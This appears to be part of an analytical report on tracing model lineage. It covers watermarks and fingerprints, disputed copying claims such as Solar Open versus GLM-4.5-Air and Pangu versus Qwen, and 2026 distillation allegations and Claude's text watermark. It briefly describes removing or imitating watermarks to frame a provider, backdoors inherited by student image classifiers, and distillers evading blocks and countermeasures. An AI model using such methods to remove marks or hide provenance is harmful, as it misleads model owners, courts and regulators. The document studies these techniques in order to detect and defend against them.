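A statistical watermark takes more work to imitate. Yoon and colleagues mention earlier research in which people mimicked a provider's watermark closely enough to frame the provider. Pan and colleagues designed a method for removing a watermark by estimating which tokens it favours, and this could presumably help with imitation too. But a rival may not need to imitate anything, since it could buy real watermarked answers and slip them into a dataset that its target is likely to use.

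Registered keys and decoy keys don't protect an innocent model that has learned the mark. They only show that the match is not a coincidence, which is true of this model too.

### What an independent verifier can check

An independent verifier can do more to guard against fabricated evidence. For a watermark, it can draw the decoy keys and run the comparison itself, so the owner can't pick decoys that score badly. For a classifier, Liu and colleagues suggest that the verifier train several models, try the accuser's pictures on them, and reject the claim if the pictures also flag these models.

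A match is evidence of descent only if the accuser registered the pictures before the suspect existed. Otherwise the accuser can query the suspect directly and design pictures that fool it but not the judge's models. An accuser who brings repeated claims could also learn how the judge's models behave, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of claims or charging for them.

The judge could also make the test pictures. If the fingerprint doesn't require changing the teacher, the owner then only has to register the model, and the judge can wait for a dispute before making the pictures. The judge can't make the test pictures for DAWN, whose marks come from customers' queries, or for dataset inference, which depends on training data that the accuser may have altered.

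Adversarial training can partly protect developers. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, it cut the share of pictures that fooled the innocent model from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy by 3.2 points and made training 3 to 30 times longer. That 32.5% still exceeds the 29% threshold for one of the six schemes.

### Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air

Honest accusers can also be mistaken if they use a statistic that is high for almost any pair of models. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, who runs the South Korean company Sionic AI, claimed that the startup Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by China's Zhipu AI. Upstage had entered Solar Open in a government project that required models trained from scratch. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko's evidence was a 96.8% similarity between parts of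 the two models' LayerNorm weights.

These weights rescale each feature inside the network. They start at 1 and mostly stay positive, which makes cosine similarity misleading. The lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.987, even though one rises where the other falls. Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average before comparing them, which gives −1 here.

Upstage made this argument at a public session on 2 January. It also pointed out that LayerNorm makes up only about 0.0004% of the model, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. Ko apologised the next day for going public before checking further. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* then withdrew the technical conclusion. It compared the models with Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model, and with INTELLECT-3, a fine-tuned copy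 of GLM-4.5-Air. The table shows each pair's results at the layer where their cosine similarity was highest.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Solar Open and Phi (unrelated) | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 (fine-tuned copy) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A comparison with Phi before the accusation would have exposed the problem. The corrected figures remove the evidence for copying, but they don't prove that Upstage trained from scratch. Sionic AI itself says LayerNorm alone can't settle the question.

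Upstage's training records bear on that more directly. KoreaTechDesk reports that the company showed logs, saved intermediate versions and a training error that started high and gradually fell, as it should when a model starts from random weights. Such records can be forged. Liu and colleagues cite an attack on a formal version of them, called proof-of-learning, that took less computation than the original training. But Upstage trained on computers supplied through the government project, so officials could in principle compare its logs with their own records. The model advanced to the project's next round.

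Naver Cloud, another entrant in the same project, is an example of real copying. Lee (2026), in *Will Naver's Sovereign Model Address the Technological Sovereignty Controversy?*, reports that the image encoder in Naver Cloud's model had a cosine similarity of 99.51% and a Pearson correlation of 98.98% with the encoder in Alibaba's Qwen. Naver acknowledged using Qwen's encoder, according to Digital Today. The government eliminated Naver for using the weights without modification, The Asia Business Daily reports.

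### Pangu and Qwen

No such admission has settled the July 2025 dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. Yoon and colleagues, who published as HonestAGI, claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of four attention matrices at every layer, then correlated each matrix's sequence of values with its counterpart in the other model. The four correlations averaged 0.927, while most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

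Huawei denied the claim the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes Huawei's research lab as saying that it had not built the model by further training another company's. Zhang (2025) reports that the accusers also cited a Qwen copyright notice left in Huawei's code. Huawei said it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Borrowed code would explain the notice even if Huawei had copied no weights. The Decoder reports that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though this does not show that the analysis was wrong.

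The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. If the spread of the weights rises with depth in two unrelated models, their sequences of spreads will correlate even when the details differ. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 have a correlation of 0.98.

Chen, Shang and Liu later applied the same kind of test to 27 pairs of unrelated models. Five pairs scored above 0.927, the highest being Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B at 0.956. Known fine-tuned copies scored at least 0.997. Pangu's lower score doesn't rule out descent, though, because Huawei reported training the model on 13 trillion tokens, far more than ordinary fine-tuning involves.

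The retest has its own problems. Its 27 pairs come from only eight models, not including Pangu. More than half the pairs scored above 0.7, so the calculation may differ from the original. Chen, Shang and Liu's own measure correlates the overall size of the weights in each layer, including the feed-forward layers. It should behave similarly when the weights average about zero, but no unrelated pair scored above 0.62 on it.

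How strongly the 0.927 score supports descent depends heavily on this uncertain false-positive rate. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that Pangu came from Qwen, and assumes that every real descendant would score at least 0.927. The result would then raise that chance to about 5% if 5 in 27 unrelated pairs also score that high, and to about 50% if only 1 in 100 do.

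## What tracing offers when models are reused

A match can be useful without proving which teacher a model came from. Someone who wants to warn the users of a flawed teacher can accept false alarms that would be unacceptable in a lawsuit.

### Finding the students of a flawed teacher

If researchers find a hidden trigger in a popular image classifier, any student built from its layers may have inherited it. But the services that run these students often don't name their teachers. Chen and colleagues tested whether they could use their image pairs to find such students.

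One test used a type of backdoor that takes effect only once a student learns the class the attacker has chosen. It covered three networks (two versions of AlexNet and one ResNet18) and three sets of images. For each set of images, each network had a backdoored copy and a clean copy, which made six candidate teachers. Each candidate had three students. The test identified the right teacher for 19 of the 27 students of backdoored teachers and 15 of the 27 students of clean ones.

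Identifying the network correctly every time and then choosing at random between its clean and backdoored copies would give the right answer for an average of 13.5 students out of 27. This is a better baseline than guessing among all six candidates, which would be right for only 4 or 5. It would match or beat the combined score of 34 out of 54 about 4% of the time. If most of the errors were confusions between the two copies, which Chen and colleagues call the most challenging part of the task, the pairs give only slight evidence about which copy a student came from.

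The clean and backdoored copies are hard to tell apart because the attacker makes the backdoored one by fine-tuning the clean one. Their deep features remain similar on most images, so a pair designed for one copy will often match on students of the other. Better pairs might help, but a test that still recognises a teacher after fine-tuning has to tolerate small changes to the weights. That tolerance makes it harder to distinguish the copies, because planting a backdoor can also be a small change.

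Suppose 100 services use one of these networks and 10 of them took the backdoored copy. At the measured rates, the test would correctly flag 7 of the 10. It would also flag up to 40 of the other 90, depending on how often it wrongly identified the backdoored copy as a clean student's teacher. Contacting at most 47 operators is less work than contacting all 100, but it would miss three of the affected services.

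It would be safer to use the fingerprint only to find students of either copy. The operators could then compare the file they downloaded with the flawed one. If the researchers know the trigger, they could also test each service for the flaw directly by sending it pictures that contain the trigger.

### How revealing the teacher helps a copier

Chen and colleagues also measured what an attacker gains from knowing the teacher. Their targets were four CIFAR10 classifiers, built from AlexNet, ResNet18, VGG16 and VGG19. The attacker sent each pictures from CIFAR100, recorded the top labels, and trained copies on the labeled pictures. Some copies started from the target's own teacher, some from one of the other three, and some from random weights.

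With 10,000 queries or more, the copies that started from the right teacher had the highest accuracy and fidelity, which is the share of test images on which copy and target agree. This held even when the attacker guessed wrong about the design of the target's new layers.

The attacker combines copied layers with distillation, and identifying the teacher first adds only a few hundred queries. A high-fidelity copy is itself dangerous because it probably shares the target's weaknesses, and the attacker can look for those weaknesses in the copy without querying the target again.

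A developer who keeps the teacher secret for this reason could still name it to a regulator or an auditor in confidence.

### Declared lineage

Most tracing would be unnecessary if developers reliably reported which models they had used. Some licences already require them to. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, requires anyone who distributes a model fine-tuned from Llama, or trained on its outputs, to begin the model's name with "Llama". The model repository Hugging Face also lets publishers name a base model in a field on the new model's page.

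A publisher can leave that field empty or fill it in wrongly. Cryptographic signatures solve part of the problem. The publisher computes a short code from the weight files, adds the code of the base model, and signs both. If every developer did this, anyone could trace a model back to its earliest ancestor and check that nobody had altered the files. But a signature proves only who made a statement. A developer who wants to hide a teacher can sign a false record, or take somebody else's weights, discard the record and publish the weights as new.

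Signed labels on pictures have the same weakness. Claude attaches a signed note to image files it produces, but saving the file again or taking a screenshot can remove the note, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

Declarations also tend to leave out distillation, because a base-model field normally records copied weights. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. A base-model field has no obvious place for this. Fortune also reports that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its agent Composer 2. Here "used" could mean copying Kimi's weights or training on its answers, and a licence might treat the two differently.

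Fingerprints can fail after heavy retraining, and they can't show whether a developer had permission. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. Both involve training on a teacher's outputs, so a student trained with the owner's consent carries the same fingerprint as one trained without it.

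Declarations and tracing work better together. A declaration gives the verifier a single candidate to check, and Nikolić and colleagues' test made almost no false matches in that situation. An auditor could check a random sample of declarations this way, and also test models with no declared base against the most widely used teachers. If one of these undeclared models matched, that would be a reason to ask its developer for training records.

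### The distillation allegations

The most prominent disputes of 2026 concern models distilled through paid services, where developers are least likely to declare the teacher and fingerprints are weakest. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the developers had got access through resellers.

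| Developer | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | How Anthropic linked the accounts to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to political questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
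| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

All of this evidence comes from account traffic. Anthropic uses "behavioral fingerprinting" to mean looking for patterns in customers' requests, and it describes no test of a student model.

Traffic can be good evidence of intent. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, which is useful mainly as training data. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. But traffic doesn't show what a developer did with the answers or how much a finished model learned from them. Outsiders also can't check the attribution, because Anthropic published totals and descriptions but not the underlying records. The totals involve some judgement,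 because one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

A larger allegation followed in June. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, describes a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which would hardly stand out in a single account, so a company has to connect the accounts to detect the campaign.

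In July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said the government had information that Moonshot had built its new model, Kimi K3, by distilling Claude Fable 5. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation and credited original improvements to the model's architecture, according to the German broadcaster DW (2026). However, a model could have a better architecture and also learn from Claude's answers.

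US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then made the only public claim of the kind a fingerprint could support. MeriTalk and Asia Times both report that he said many Chinese models carried "watermarks of our U.S. large language models". Neither report identifies the watermark, the models or the test. Bessent may have meant a statistical watermark or something looser, such as a model calling itself Claude, which is weak evidence of distillation. Without a method or an error rate, nobody else can assess the claim.

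### The September advisory

On 8 September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published the most detailed official account, their advisory on *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

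According to the agencies' summary, the companies reached the models by spreading requests over cloud providers and resellers known as "transfer stations", switching routes automatically when one was blocked, and sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies link some teachers to specific students, for example Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 and GPT-4o to Kimi K2. But in their accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot, they don't explain how they established these links or report any tests of the student models.

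The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, about eight months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used it for a later version of V3, but not within the stated period. This discrepancy may be due to careless drafting and doesn't refute the accusation, but it makes the missing explanation more important.

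China's government rejected the advisory the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson urged the US to stop making "unfounded accusations" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry said the allegations were groundless and lacked a legal basis (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It also described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the US. The ministry had made a similar argument about Kimi K3 in July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

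Tests of the students could add evidence to this exchange of statements. Several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, and Anthropic may have kept the answers it sent to the accounts it identified. Watermark tests work best under these conditions, but the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic reported in February and June took place before Claude's text carried a watermark. A verifier would have to rely on natural fingerprints, which can't easily distinguish a student of Claude from a model that picked up Claude's style from text on the web.

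The agencies also advise American companies to "subtly alter" the answers they send to suspected distillers, to make them less useful for training. A company could plant a fingerprint in the same answers, as Xu and colleagues propose. The fingerprint would have to be hard to notice, because the agencies say that the Chinese companies check the quality of the answers to detect such countermeasures. Xu and colleagues' fingerprint caused mistakes in maths answers, which might well reveal it.

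### Claude's text watermark

Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude's text on 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the watermark is there to comply with the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content from August 2026. About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, have signed a code of practice on how to do this. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to restrict it to one region.

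The method is a version of Google's SynthID-Text, a watermark that changes only the source of randomness. Anthropic first promised the watermark for new models and has since added it to older ones, back to Claude Opus 3. For six of the older models, Anthropic warns that the watermark may be unreliable when a customer changes the temperature or similar sampling settings.

Neither of Anthropic's two pages about the watermark mentions distillation. The earlier allegations all predate the watermark, and the agencies' September summary doesn't mention a watermark test. So none of the accusations described above is known to rest on Claude's watermark, and Bessent's remark can't have referred to it.

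Claude's watermark could still help trace students trained on its text from now on, but it isn't designed for this. Students inherit a mark less easily when it depends on several preceding words, as this one does. Anthropic also says code usually carries less of the mark. Coding was one of the main targets in the February campaigns, so much of the text that distillers want most would be only lightly marked.

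If a developer buys 150,000 watermarked answers of 1,000 tokens each and mixes them into 3 billion tokens of training text, about 5% of the text is watermarked. That share was enough for Sander and colleagues' open-weight test, which used a different watermark, but even 10% was too little for WM-Basin.

Access to the key is another obstacle. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to groups such as regulators, law enforcement and independent researchers. If the detector only scores finished text, these groups could use it on a student's answers, but the inherited mark is faintest there. The much stronger open-weight test requires the key, or at least a service that scores a student's predictions one by one. For now, a court or regulator would depend on Anthropic to run this test or to share the key with an expert.

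To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic also left out of the watermark any information about who received the text, so it can't show which account an answer came from. As people publish more text that Claude wrote, translated or edited, models trained on web pages may pick up traces of the watermark by accident. A verifier would then have to compare a suspect with other models trained on web text from the same period, because older models would have fewer of these traces and would make an innocent suspect look guilty.

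### Copyright, contract and what a p-value adds

Copyright is poorly suited to disputes over distillation. In the United States it protects only works with a human author, so text that a model writes by itself generally has no copyright to infringe. Other countries' rules differ. If a prompt contains enough of a person's own writing for the output to be protected, the rights would more naturally belong to that person than to the model's owner. Anthropic says that the watermark does not show who owns a text.

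Even if the outputs were protected, a distiller could argue that training on them is fair use. AI companies make the same argument about the books and web pages they train on. In a post quoted in PetaPixel's *The US is Concerned Over ‘IP Theft’ by Chinese AI Labs* (2026), Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella called it "ironic" that model providers rely on fair use and then restrict distillation in their terms.

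Those terms are the firmer basis for a claim. In February, Anthropic accused the developers of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions, and the American agencies also refer to violations of terms of use. But a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. A developer that bought answers from a reseller, or downloaded them from a public dataset, may never have accepted the terms for using the teacher. Suing a company in another country is even harder.

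US trade-secret law might apply to some of these cases. It allows people to learn a secret by reverse engineering but not by misrepresentation, so using fake accounts to collect a model's answers could matter more to a claim than training on them. The model's owner would first have to persuade a court that something it reveals answer by answer to paying customers is a secret.

Copying weights raises different questions, because the student then contains a modified version of the teacher. Whether copyright covers weights is unsettled, but the licence on an open-weight model can also work as a contract. The tests for copied layers and fine-tuned base models could help show that a developer used the model in a way the licence does not allow.

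Governments have other options. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that current US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale, but after the accusations about Kimi K3, Bessent said financial sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology, were both possible. Neither would require the government to win a lawsuit against the developer, so officials could act on intelligence they never publish.

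In a contract case, account records can show that a developer obtained the teacher's answers, but not that it trained a model on them. A test of the student can show that it learned from text like those answers, which matters if the contract forbids training a competing model but allows other uses. The test's p-value doesn't measure how much the student gained from the teacher, so it is of little use in calculating damages.

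A positive test result also does not show how the text reached the student. Suppose a judge starts with a 40% chance that a developer deliberately distilled Claude, a 40% chance that it trained on Claude's answers by accident, and a 20% chance that it used no text from Claude. Suppose the test is positive for 90% of deliberate distillers, 60% of accidental ones, and 0.1% of models with no text from Claude. After a positive result, the chance of deliberate distillation is about 60% and that of accidental training is about 40%.

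That rise from 40% to 60% could decide a US civil case, where the claimant usually has to show only that its account is more likely than not. Half of the rise comes from ruling out the possibility that the model was trained on no text from Claude, and the other half comes from the assumption that deliberate distillation is easier to detect. Lowering the false-positive rate from 0.1% to one in a billion would leave both figures almost unchanged. Records that tie the developer's staff to the queries would be far more useful for distinguishing deliberate distillation from an accident.
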